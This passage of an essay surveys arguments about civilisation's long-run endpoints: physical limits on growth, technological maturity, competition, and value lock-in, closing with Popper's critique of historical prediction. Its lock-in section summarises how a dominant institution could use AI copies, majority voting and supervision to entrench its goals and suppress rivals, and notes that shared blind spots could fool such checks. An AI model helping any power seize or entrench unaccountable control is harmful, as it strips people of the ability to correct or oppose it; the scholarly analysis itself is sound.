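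One sound design is enough to show that a capability is possible, but if one design fails, another might still work. Establishing an upper limit therefore requires an argument that covers every design, such as the argument that nothing can travel faster than light. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) has an appendix on method that treats upper and lower bounds separately.

Showing that a machine would work is also different from showing that we can get to it from here. A complete stone arch is stable, but a half-built one falls down without scaffolding. After covering the physics and the machines, Drexler's *Nanosystems* addresses this problem in a separate part on development, which works backwards from the finished manufacturing system through simpler ones. Bostrom says that this kind of theoretical work can also cover possible routes to a technology. Work that covers those routes is partly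 path-based.

The method deserves more confidence when scientists understand the relevant physics well, as they did for rockets. Drexler's own proposal, machines that build large objects with atomic precision, is much more contested. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found little consensus about whether such machines are feasible, how they could be developed, or when, if ever, that might happen. The Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* argues against relying on the technology because nobody knows how long it would take to develop.

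Nick Szabo defends such work more strongly than most, writing in *Theoretical Applied Science* that projections more than fifty years ahead that ignore it are "at best complete nonsense". This seems too strong, since the method yields no forecasts by itself, but a forecaster who has never asked what is possible may easily overlook the most important development.

### Why growth has to slow

Physics can also rule futures out. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have multiplied by

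$$1.02^{8200} = e^{8200 \ln 1.02} \approx e^{162.4} \approx 3\times 10^{70}.$$

He then estimates that our galaxy contains about $5\times10^{69}$ atoms, by dividing a high estimate of its mass (4.5 trillion Suns) by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Even fewer atoms would be within reach, since nobody could travel more than 8,200 light-years in that time and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

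Robin Hanson had made a similar argument in *Limits to growth* (Hanson 2009), and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his figures. If the world economy doubled every fifteen years, it would grow by a factor of $10^{200}$ in ten thousand years, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of $10^{140}$ people at today's standard of living.

The exact inputs hardly matter. At a growth rate *g*, output multiplies by a factor *M* in

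$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. If Karnofsky's count of atoms were a thousand times too low, growth at 2% could continue for only about 350 years longer. The growth rate makes more difference:

| Annual growth | Years until output has multiplied by 10⁷⁰ |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 161,000 |
| 1% | about 16,200 |
| 2% | about 8,100 |
| 3% | about 5,500 |
| 100% | about 230 |

Moving into space doesn't remove the limit. Settlers can add resources only polynomially, too slowly to keep up with exponential growth (*Staving off cosmic Malthus*, 2009). If civilisation expands at a constant speed through evenly spread matter, the matter within reach grows with the cube of the time *t* since the expansion began, so its annual growth rate is about 3/*t*. That rate falls below 2% after 150 years and is 0.3% after 1,000 years.

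According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use keeps growing at 2% a year, it will match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. If all that growth happened on Earth, the surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

The obvious reply is that an economy produces value, which isn't made of atoms or energy. People might come to value some new experience enormously without using any more material. Karnofsky answers this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines that a single second of bliss is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a whole year of such seconds, and a person living such a year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at 2% would reach even this total in about 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later the economy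 would have to be another 20 billion times larger. (Karnofsky puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but at 2% growth a factor of ten takes only 116 years.)

This is a good reason to doubt that growth will continue, but it isn't a proof, and Karnofsky says he never meant it as one. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter objects that most people's intuitions about value per atom don't establish where the physical limit is. The same commenter quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If that is right, and each state has a finite value, then the value of a fixed region has a maximum. But we can't work out how high that maximum is just by counting atoms, since even 233 two-way switches can be set in more than $10^{70}$ different ways.

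Physics alone shows that exponential growth in the use of matter or energy has to end. Exponential growth in *value* also has to end if there is a limit to the value that a given amount of matter can provide. This second conclusion is weaker because its premise, though very plausible, is about value as well as physics.

We can't infer from either conclusion when growth will slow. The figure of 8,200 years is a rough ceiling, and growth could stop next century without contradicting the calculation. Karnofsky leaves three main possibilities open: growth could fade away, a catastrophe could end it, or it could first become much faster. If the economy doubled every year, perhaps because AI was doing the research, he estimates it would reach the same limit in about 250 years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) addresses a similar question about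 how far AI systems could go in designing better AI systems before reaching physical limits.

Physical limits on growth also don't determine how people will live once it slows. Hanson argues that economic growth must eventually fall below the rate at which population could grow. He expects evolution to favour people who have many children despite modern conditions, until most of their descendants live at subsistence level. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on premises about reproduction and whether anybody limits it, not just on the number of atoms in the galaxy.

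### Expansion and optimized futures

Bostrom pictures a sphere of technology spreading out from the Earth by means of von Neumann probes, machines that travel to a planet, build a factory there and launch more probes. He suggests that a race to settle space could follow. If it did, the fastest settlers would form the frontier, so competition might push the edge of the sphere towards the highest practical speed even if most people preferred to go slowly. At half the speed of light, the sphere would have a radius of 50,000 light-years after 100,000 years, regardless of who governed it.

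We can infer much less from competition and the speed of light about what happens inside the sphere. Bostrom imagines the settlers turning matter into the best possible material for computing, but the same computer can run very different programs. He concludes that choices made this century could have extensive consequences.

Magnus Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* examines futures in which technology is practically optimal in important areas such as computing, data storage, travel and manufacturing. Vinding calls such a future plausible, by which he means perhaps more than 10% likely. His reasons are that agents with almost any goals will want more efficient means of achieving them, and that human technology has improved without any overall plan.

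Vinding argues that optimized futures are worth studying even if they have only a one-in-ten chance of happening, because they would probably contain the most sentient beings and so matter more than their probability suggests. A single analysis could also apply to many different civilisations, including human-controlled, AI-controlled and alien ones, because they might all end up with the same technology. And the assumption of an optimized future is restrictive enough to support further inferences. For example, under Drexler's Second Law, as Edge gives it, a technology close to the limits of physics "must build with atomic precision".

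Vinding considers the objection that physics may hold undiscovered potential. He replies that people would presumably discover and exhaust that too, only later. This is a good defence of the claim that there are limits *somewhere*, but it makes it harder to say what technology at the limits will be like. Vinding's own argument raises another difficulty, because he expects agents to improve their technology as long as doing so is cost-effective. They might therefore stop well short of the physical limits. Where they stop would depend on how much they want the next improvement, so civilisations that want different things could stop at different points.

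Vinding also estimates that computing could reach its limits within about 250 years if current rates of progress persist. This condition matters because exponential trends can slow down long before they reach physical limits.

Even with fixed technology, he thinks a civilisation could still vary a lot in how much space it occupies, what it knows, which algorithms it runs and what it values. Its most valuable resource might be information about other advanced civilisations, since they would be its only serious rivals. This makes Bostrom's sphere less predictable, even from outside. The sphere expands predictably only if someone wants to expand and nobody can stop them, and Vinding suggests that a civilisation might delay aggressive expansion because it would interfere with learning how others develop, or because distant settlements might drift away from its values.

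Vinding concludes that pushing for better technology may do little good in the long run, because people will probably develop it anyway. He would rather improve values and institutions, which seem more open to influence. This follows if technology converges but values don't, and if the timing of each technology matters little.

### Capability, choice and the order of arrival

Even if we knew everything a mature civilisation could do, we would not know what it would choose to do. For example, Bostrom's simulation argument leaves open the possibility that many civilisations gain the ability to simulate their ancestors in detail, but almost none are interested in doing so. In general, as a civilisation becomes able to do more, its physical limits explain less of its behaviour, so we need to know more about its values.

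The order in which technologies arrive is a more serious problem, because it can determine whether any civilisation reaches maturity. Bostrom expects the same fields to produce both dangers and protection. Biotechnology might produce deadlier viruses as well as better vaccines, and superintelligence might threaten humanity or help it survive other threats. The order could also determine who reaches maturity, because the first group to gain a decisive technology might be able to stop everyone else from doing so.

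A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a weapon capable of killing everyone arrives at an average rate of *a* per century and a complete defence against it at a rate of *b*. Whenever people have the weapon without the defence, they face extinction at a rate of *h*. The defence might come first. If it doesn't, it has to come before the catastrophe. The chance of survival is therefore

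$$P(\text{survival}) = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If all three rates are one per century, humanity has a 75% chance of surviving. Tripling only the rate for the defence raises this to 94%, and tripling only the rate for the weapon lowers it to about 63%. Doubling both from one per century raises it to 83%, because people then spend less time exposed. Faster progress can therefore be safer in this model even when the defence is no more likely to come first, but not if the extra research also makes a catastrophe more likely.

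A defender of the completion conjecture might reply that nobody can choose whether a weapon or the defence against it comes first, since the same discoveries often lead to both. This is probably true in some cases, but the order still affects who survives, even when people can't do much about it.

Bostrom's conjecture holds throughout this model. Every civilisation that survives eventually has both technologies. In every civilisation that dies out, research has ceased, so the conjecture does not apply. Someone certain that the conjecture was true would still not know whether humanity's chance of survival was 63% or 94%.

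## Arguments that civilisation will settle into a lasting state

We can't tell from the limits of physics whether civilisation will survive or what its survivors will want. Another group of arguments about both questions is based on which conditions could last. If a civilisation can leave some conditions but not others, we should expect it to end up, after enough time, in one it can't leave.

### Bostrom's four families

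Bostrom applies this reasoning to his four families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, technology rises and falls within a narrow band for ever, while in a plateau it levels off and stays within the band. He argues that over longer periods civilisation becomes less likely to stay inside the band, so extinction and posthumanity become more likely.

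Extinction is the clearest case because it is an absorbing state, which a species cannot leave once it has entered. But humanity's extinction might not permanently end civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking both figures as 50%, only a quarter of such extinctions would leave the region permanently without civilisation. Nobody has direct evidence for either figure.

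Posthumanity is a less secure endpoint. The chance that civilisation has ever reached it can only rise, but a posthuman civilisation could later fall back. Bostrom suggests that this risk would shrink over time, for example once people had spread to other solar systems.

An endless cycle of global collapse and recovery would need an unusual cause. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that studied earlier collapses and tried to avoid another, without ever killing everybody. Every collapse so far has been local, and other societies have carried on.

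To see how quickly the chance of leaving the cycle would have to shrink for the pattern to last, let $p_k$ be the chance that cycle *k* is the last, given that the pattern has continued until then. The chance that the pattern survives *n* cycles is

$$S_n = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If $p_k = 1/(k+1)$, the chance of ending is a half in the first cycle, a third in the second, and so on. Most of the terms cancel, leaving $S_n = 1/(n+1)$. The pattern then has a 1% chance of surviving 99 cycles and is certain to end eventually, even though the chance of ending in any one cycle approaches zero. But if $p_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, then $S_n = (n+2)/(2n+2)$, which never falls below a half. In general, the pattern must end if the chances of ending add up to infinity, and may last for ever if their sum is finite.

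Recurrent collapse probably fails this test. Each cycle might make a breakthrough harder by using up easily reached fuels and ores, and people who had survived many collapses might get better at surviving. But the cycle would last only if breakthrough and extinction both became almost impossible, and extinction is eventually unavoidable on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, cite a prediction that changes in the Sun will kill all plants and animals here within one to two billion years. Baum, Armstrong, Ekenstedt and colleagues (2019) also find that civilisation is unlikely to stay on its present course into the distant future, especially because of long-term astronomical processes.

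The plateau is harder to rule out. Bostrom grants that it is more durable, because a very stable political system with powerful surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo, deliberately pushing the chance of change towards zero. If we think there is a 10% chance that civilisation will end up on a plateau under a government that succeeds in this, the probability of a plateau will not fall below 10% however far ahead we look, at least until the ageing Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. To conclude that time alone will end the plateau, we would have to be certain that no such government can exist.

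### Selection by competition

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, distinguishes two ways in which values might stop changing. A lasting power with stable values could take over the world and prevent change. Or, with nobody in charge, competition could make the fittest values the most common. Hanson was reviewing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which he thinks mixes up the two. They are easy to confuse because both end with stable values, but their premises are nearly opposite, since the first requires a power that ends competition and the second requires competition to continue.

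An argument from selection assumes that many independent groups differ in values or practices that affect how fast they grow or how well they hold territory. It also assumes that groups pass these traits on, and that the same traits stay advantageous for long enough. If so, the advantageous traits will spread almost everywhere, whether or not anybody wants them to.

In the simplest case, a group whose resources keep growing faster than everyone else's will end up with nearly all the world's resources, even if it starts with few, as long as nobody destroys it while it is small. Suppose its resources grow by 0.1 percentage points a year more than everyone else's. If it starts with half the world's resources, it will have 99% of them after about 4,600 years. If it starts with only 1%, that takes about 9,200 years.

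In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, although most people would probably not have chosen the change.

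The industrial revolution transformed farming societies, so farming was not an endpoint. Assadi suggests two ways competition could have a permanent effect. If technology eventually stops changing, the practices that win at that level of technology might stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what people want, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would choose a different one than they would have otherwise.

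This kind of competitive pressure seems weak today. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous, and that these restrictions seem to put them at an economic disadvantage. But competition may be weak only because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes before selection has time to take effect, and neither condition has to last.

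A better reason for doubt is that biological evolution hasn't settled into a lasting mix of species after billions of years, although some species have changed little over very long periods. One explanation is that each species competes with others that are also evolving, so what counts as fit keeps changing. The same could happen among civilisations after technology had stopped improving. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the most common strategy can keep changing for ever, even under fixed rules.

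People who expect selection to decide the outcome can fall back on the broader prediction that the universe will be full of beings that are good at reproducing, without knowing much else about them. This would follow from a future Assadi describes, in which settlers spread through space and those who use resources only to make more settlers gradually crowd out everyone else.

Even this depends on values making a difference to who wins. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that once AI systems can pursue any goal equally well, they may mostly not. A group that wanted to fill the galaxy with temples could put off building them and expand just as fast as a group that cared only about expansion. The advantage of 0.1 percentage points would then disappear, and each group would keep whatever share it started with. So the same competition that makes early winners irrelevant when values affect growth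 makes them decisive when values don't. (The temple builders do have to be patient. A group that insisted on having its temples now would still fall behind.)

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition will decide the future whenever all three are absent, then the probability that it does so is at least

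$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination} \mid \text{no government}) \times P(\text{no defence} \mid \text{neither}).$$

Someone who put each of these at 50% would have to accept at least a 12.5% probability. The true figure could be much higher, but the conditions also have to last. A world government that fell after 500 years would only postpone the competition, as would one that let a single fast-growing group escape.

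### How a power could last

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, such as a world government. He extrapolates from the historical trend towards larger social units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. Better surveillance and AI might help to complete the trend, although cryptography could work against it. *The Future of Darwinism* discusses whether the process by which parts come together under a central authority for mutual benefit will end in a world government. But it notes that competition may continue among the parts of an organism, perhaps even among neurons.

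The trend is modest evidence, because the last step, unlike all the earlier ones, would remove every outside rival. The prediction is also very coarse, since a singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. If we know that one will form, we can infer that somebody will be able to solve global coordination problems, but not what they will do with that power.

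Arguments for lock-in are meant to explain how such a power could keep its goals as well as its position. Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this century could be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is an attempt at such a report.

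Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are roughly those that an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Extinction counts as lock-in. So would a wave of independent space settlers leaving in different directions, if it made global coordination permanently impossible. In *global value lock-in*, powerful actors could have come to hold many different values before a certain time, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

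Toby Ord's *The Precipice* instead describes lock-in as a condition that is almost impossible to change, which raises the question of who is unable to change it. MacAskill observes that a regime may last because its rulers never reform it, even though they could. The definition based on uncertainty covers this case, but it doesn't distinguish a tyrant's whim from a conclusion that a society reached after centuries of thought.

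The mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution that wanted to pursue a goal for millions of years would then take five steps.

1. **Store the goal in a mind.** Nobody can ask a written constitution what its authors would have thought about a technology they never imagined. But an AGI could discuss the goal with the founders at length and later answer such questions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
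2. **Correct copying errors.** Computers can compare several copies of the AGI and keep whatever most of them contain. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error at some point in the data, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.
3. **Keep copies far apart.** Majority voting fails if an earthquake destroys every copy, so the institution stores them in many places and replaces any that it loses. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.
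4. **Use the originals to check later versions.** The AI systems that do the institution's work have to learn, and learning might change what they want. The institution can reset them often and have less experienced copies supervise them. In a hard case, it can start up several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them debate the decision.
5. **Prevent disruption.** Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than there are humans or disloyal ones, and watch for anyone who was building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival or escaping into space.

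If some argument kept corrupting its AI systems, the institution could ban that line of thought. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Complete stagnation is also the version of Bostrom's plateau that he finds hardest to rule out.

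The endpoint in this argument depends almost entirely on who takes power and what they want, unless careful reflection would lead everyone to similar conclusions. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues accept that only institutions that refused to reflect on some questions could keep different goals.

They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They think the case is solid on storing goals and defending a dominant institution, but they are less sure that people can give AI systems the intended goals and stop those goals from drifting. This doubt matters a great deal, because an institution needs an average failure rate of about one in ten million per year to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Testing couldn't establish such a rate directly, since an institution with a failure rate of one in a thousand per year would also have a 90% chance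 of surviving its first century.

The checks in step 4 also have a weakness that majority voting can't remove, which is that copies of the same mind have the same blind spots. Voting works well against independent errors, but an argument that exploits a flaw in one copy's reasoning may fool all of them, including the checkers. Briefing the copies differently would help somewhat, though nobody knows how much.

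An institution would not need all this reliability at the beginning. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Their chance of success follows the same mathematics as Bostrom's cycles. If every stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has only a 17% chance of completing the 17 stages needed to pass a million years. But if the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. So its rulers need to make each stage safer than the last, even though each is twice as long.

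### Immortality, design and the settlement of space

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could make values last. The most obvious is immortality, since rulers who never died would not have to hand power to successors with different views. But long life alone may have little effect. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

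Copying his own mind might help a dictator more. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human could conflict with one another, because each would want things for itself.

MacAskill thinks that most future beings will probably be AI systems, and that people will be able to choose what those systems want. A dictator could then design a population to be loyal and would not need to watch it. Even without a dictator, values could become fixed if every parent and company created beings that shared the moral views of the day, because no new generation would question those views. However, this would happen only if people chose to pass on their own opinions, and they could instead design successors who were more willing to change their minds than we are.

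People might also modify their own minds. A religious believer could remove their ability to doubt, or a party member could make their political loyalty permanent, perhaps under pressure from friends to prove their commitment. Some changes would leave the person unwilling to undo them, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish never to lose that wish. Such early choices could last as long as the people who made them, but they would shape civilisation as a whole only if those people also kept power.

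MacAskill's last mechanism works even if no single power takes over. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so star systems could be allocated soon after the technology arrives. If they went to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at that time would get nearly everything, and an auction would favour the richest.

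Early winners matter enormously in this scenario, but competition may determine who they are. Under finders keepers, the groups best at rushing into space gain the most, so one brief round of selection could have permanent effects. The division of territory is also the main thing that lasts, since a group that is safe from invasion can still change its mind. Even the territory may not be entirely fixed, as MacAskill expects that some star systems might change hands through trade or gifts.

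A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asks whether natural selection would start again if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another. It would if attackers had the advantage and the institutions couldn't make binding agreements. MacAskill thinks they could make such agreements by designing all their military and police AI systems to enforce a treaty. Each side would then have to verify the true goals of the other side's systems.

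### Will values ever stop changing?

The obvious objection is that civilisation has never settled into a lasting state before. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't have to continue, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can have a stable end, but not that history has one, because we know that friction stops a roulette ball and have not measured anything similar in history.

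A stronger reply is that the known causes of change could disappear. Finnveden and colleagues list four causes. Foreign powers overthrow regimes, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors have other ideas. New technologies favour new values, as farming probably favoured hierarchy. Subjects or soldiers rebel. A dominant world institution would have no foreign enemies, its AI systems would not age or rebel, and there would be no new technologies after technological maturity. This seems right about the four causes, but they say their list may be incomplete, and the long record of failed regimes is still some evidence of unlisted causes.

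Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live for ever, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, yet people keep changing it and it still "rots". Firms, however, can't consult a stored copy of their founder's mind, and they have to respond to rivals and new technology. An institution with the original minds in storage and no rivals would be in a different position. So Hanson's argument is good against relying on immortality alone, but weaker against the whole combination in *AGI and Lock-in*. He also doubts that any one power will take over, because the only remotely plausible route he sees is a single AI system very quickly outgrowing everyone else.

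In his book, MacAskill hoped that humanity would spend centuries reflecting on its values before making any irreversible choice, while institutions limited competition. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself freeze values, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

Even a power that ruled everything descended from Earth would eventually meet aliens, in roughly a billion years by Hanson's estimate. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this could end a lock-in, unless defenders have the advantage in space. If civilisation could otherwise last a trillion years, a regime that fell after a billion would have ruled for only 0.1% of that time. That is too short to be an endpoint in the sense used here, but Finnveden and colleagues would still count it as lock-in because it lasted more than a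 few million years.

Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, gives an abstract argument that values will stop changing. He compares values that can drift to a golf ball rolling at random around a course, which may sooner or later fall into a hole and stay there unless something knocks it out. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument, which assumes a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state. They add that if stable states ever became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest some stabilisation had already happened.

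That last step is true only in a limited sense. A society might spread out so widely that no group could ever impose its values on the rest. The absence of a ruler would then be stable, even if values kept changing everywhere. Tomasik accepts that civilisation might never settle into a lasting state.

He gives three reasons why preserving goals looks hard. A future AI civilisation may be a society of many interacting parts, like an economy or even a human brain, with no single place where its goals are written down. Computer systems are also much easier to change than brains, so without strong safeguards their goals might drift faster than ours. And when an AI system improves itself, it has to judge whether a more intelligent successor will share its goals, and competition might push it to accept one it has not fully checked. A dominant institution would not face such competition and could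 stop improving itself, so the last two reasons apply mainly to a world with several rival powers.

Tomasik also considers an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the distribution of values might become fairly stable even without a dominant power. Machines may serve their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, and more of the world's income may come from investments and less from wages paid to people with different values. Someone who owned 10% of the world's wealth could then expect to keep about 10%. Tomasik replies that investment returns vary, and that wars, revolutions and hostile coalitions redistribute wealth. Christiano accepts that the share is constant only in expectation.

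If owners' shares rise and fall at random, with no tendency in either direction, until one owner has everything, then an owner who starts with 10% has a 10% chance of ending up with it all and a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. Chance therefore determines whose values last, even though each owner's expected share never changes.

Tomasik finds it very unclear whether any civilisation will preserve its goals, and leans towards thinking that doing so is hard. He is more confident that values could drift a great deal first. He writes that it would be very surprising if, of all the forms of life that have existed over billions of years, ours happened to be the one whose values lasted. This is a fair starting point, but evidence can outweigh it, as when someone checks a lottery ticket and finds that they have won. The relevant evidence is about how soon anyone could build the kind of institution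 that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Values have little time to drift if that is possible within a few decades, but if it takes 100,000 years, we can know almost nothing about which values the institution would preserve.

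## The argument that an endpoint cannot be foreseen without a path

*AGI and Lock-in* explains how an institution could keep its goals for millions of years, but it assumes that the institution already dominates the world. How any institution would come to dominate the world is a question about the path. Critics of endpoint-based reasoning think that forecasters who skip such questions shouldn't be confident about the answers.

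Anyone who gives an endpoint a probability of 90% must also believe that all the paths leading anywhere else have a combined probability of at most 10%. A necessary step might turn out to be impossible, civilisation might fall into some other permanent state on the way, or people might discover something that changes where they can go or want to go. There are an enormous number of such possible histories, and it is hard to see how someone who has not described even one of them could know how probable they are together. This argument does not depend on the future being unknowable.

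### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Popper turned the point about discoveries into a general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history, but we cannot predict by rational methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". We therefore cannot predict the future course of history. He was arguing against "historicism", the view that social scientists should aim to predict history and can do so by finding its laws or trends. Marxism was his main example.

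The argument is most convincing for discoveries that require new concepts. Nobody in Newton's time could have predicted quantum mechanics in any detail, because they would have needed the theory to state the prediction. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that much of what people will know in future is inscrutable to us now, and that the exceptions are mainly facts about the past. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Ben Chugg extends the point to problems, because future problems will depend on solutions to present ones that nobody has discovered yet. No one a thousand years ago could have foreseen factory farming or climate change.

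Logically, though, the argument establishes less than Popper thought. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that he counts something as future knowledge only if we don't have it now, so it is true by definition that we don't have it. This doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, just as telling students that they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know doesn't show that their exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep changing history, but as an inference from the past, not as a matter of logic. Even if we can't foresee every important development, we may foresee some. People at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make it.

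This reply especially helps endpoint claims, because they are usually coarse. Predicting that people will one day be able to do something is much easier than knowing how they will do it. McDonough's summary of Popper still raises a practical worry, that an advance nobody could have foreseen might thwart any prediction about human development. How serious that worry is depends on the prediction. A new weapon could easily upset a forecast that a particular kind of world government will last, but it is much harder to imagine a discovery that would let anyone travel faster than light.

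Popper himself said that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Social scientists can still predict that certain developments will follow *under certain conditions*.

### Laws, trends and longtermism

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani treats longtermism as a new form of historicism and uses Popper's argument against it. One target is a table in which Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives per century. The results run from $10^{14}$ future lives, if we stay on Earth for a million years, to $10^{45}$, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Masrani objects that this assumes a trend will continue for ever. But the multiplication only gives the number of people there would be if a scenario came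 true. Assigning the scenario a probability does make a forecast, and Masrani is right to ask where that probability comes from.

Masrani also thinks such beliefs are dangerous. Popper, who was briefly a communist, later described how the doctrine's reasoning had trapped him: if a better world was certain to come, everyone had a duty to help bring it about, and anyone who resisted shared the blame for the deaths along the way. He came to favor piecemeal reform instead. Masrani sees the same pattern in longtermists who say that humanity must first make itself safe and that the rest can wait. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the communists Popper described thought the outcome was inevitable, whereas longtermists generally worry that humanity will miss a good future.

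Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute whose replies Masrani summarises, argued that Popper's reasoning would prove too much. The effects of climate change in 2100 depend on social, economic and technological developments that nobody can predict in Popper's sense, yet few people conclude that we should do nothing about climate change. Daniel also asked why longtermists couldn't be content with conditional predictions. He thought forecasting the dangers of AI was harder than forecasting the climate, but not a different kind of problem.

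Masrani disagrees, because climate forecasts rely on laws, while forecasts about AI rely on trends, which can stop. A law holds everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Extrapolating from a child's first two years of growth, however, could lead parents to expect a fifty-foot adult, and nothing guarantees that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling every two years.

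The distinction is a good one, but it separates the two kinds of forecast less neatly than Masrani thinks. Physicists can estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but they can't derive future emissions from physics, so any projection for 2100 mixes laws with assumptions about society. Endpoint arguments also mix laws with assumptions. Vinding extrapolates a trend to date the limits of computing. Karnofsky, by contrast, concludes that a trend in economic growth has to stop, which Masrani could readily accept. Bostrom's argument that cycles of collapse must eventually end doesn't depend on a trend.

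So physical limits and conditional predictions both survive Popper's argument. The move from a conditional prediction to a forecast is in more trouble. Bostrom's completion conjecture applies only if research continues, and a discovery that nobody foresaw could end it, for example by making a catastrophe easier to cause. A forecaster can estimate how likely research is to continue but can't derive the probability from a law. (Nor does Popper's argument help anyone who is sure that some technology will *never* arrive, since they are predicting what scientists will fail to discover.)

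Chugg accepts that these probabilities differ from ordinary estimates only in degree, but thinks we should be more sceptical the greater the difference. If one person believes that work on AI safety will reduce existential risk by 5%, and another puts the figure at $10^{-19}$%, Chugg sees no way to choose between them. A reader replied that we can check how each person's other predictions turned out, and should distrust anyone who claims to be accurate about one-in-ten-billion chances but isn't accurate about one-in-ten chances. This test is sensible, but it assumes that people who are good at short-range predictions are also better than others at long-range ones.

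### The burden of proof

Suppose an inventor shows a physicist a perpetual motion machine with hundreds of wheels and magnets. The physicist can predict that it will stop without tracing how any of the wheels turn, because conservation of energy applies to every arrangement of them. Similarly, someone who predicts civilisation's endpoint without a path has good reason to be confident only if they have an argument that covers nearly all the paths.

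How much a forecaster has to prove depends on how much they claim. A forecaster who gives an endpoint a probability of 10% has to show only that the paths leading there have a combined probability of 10%. Calling an endpoint very unlikely also requires an argument, because it is a confident claim about nearly all the paths. Critics sometimes write as if it were enough that nobody can describe a path to the endpoint.

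Describing one path is not enough to justify a confident forecast. If paths *A*, *B* and *C* all lead to endpoint *E*, and only one of them can happen, then

$$P(E) \ge P(A)+P(B)+P(C) \ge P(A).$$

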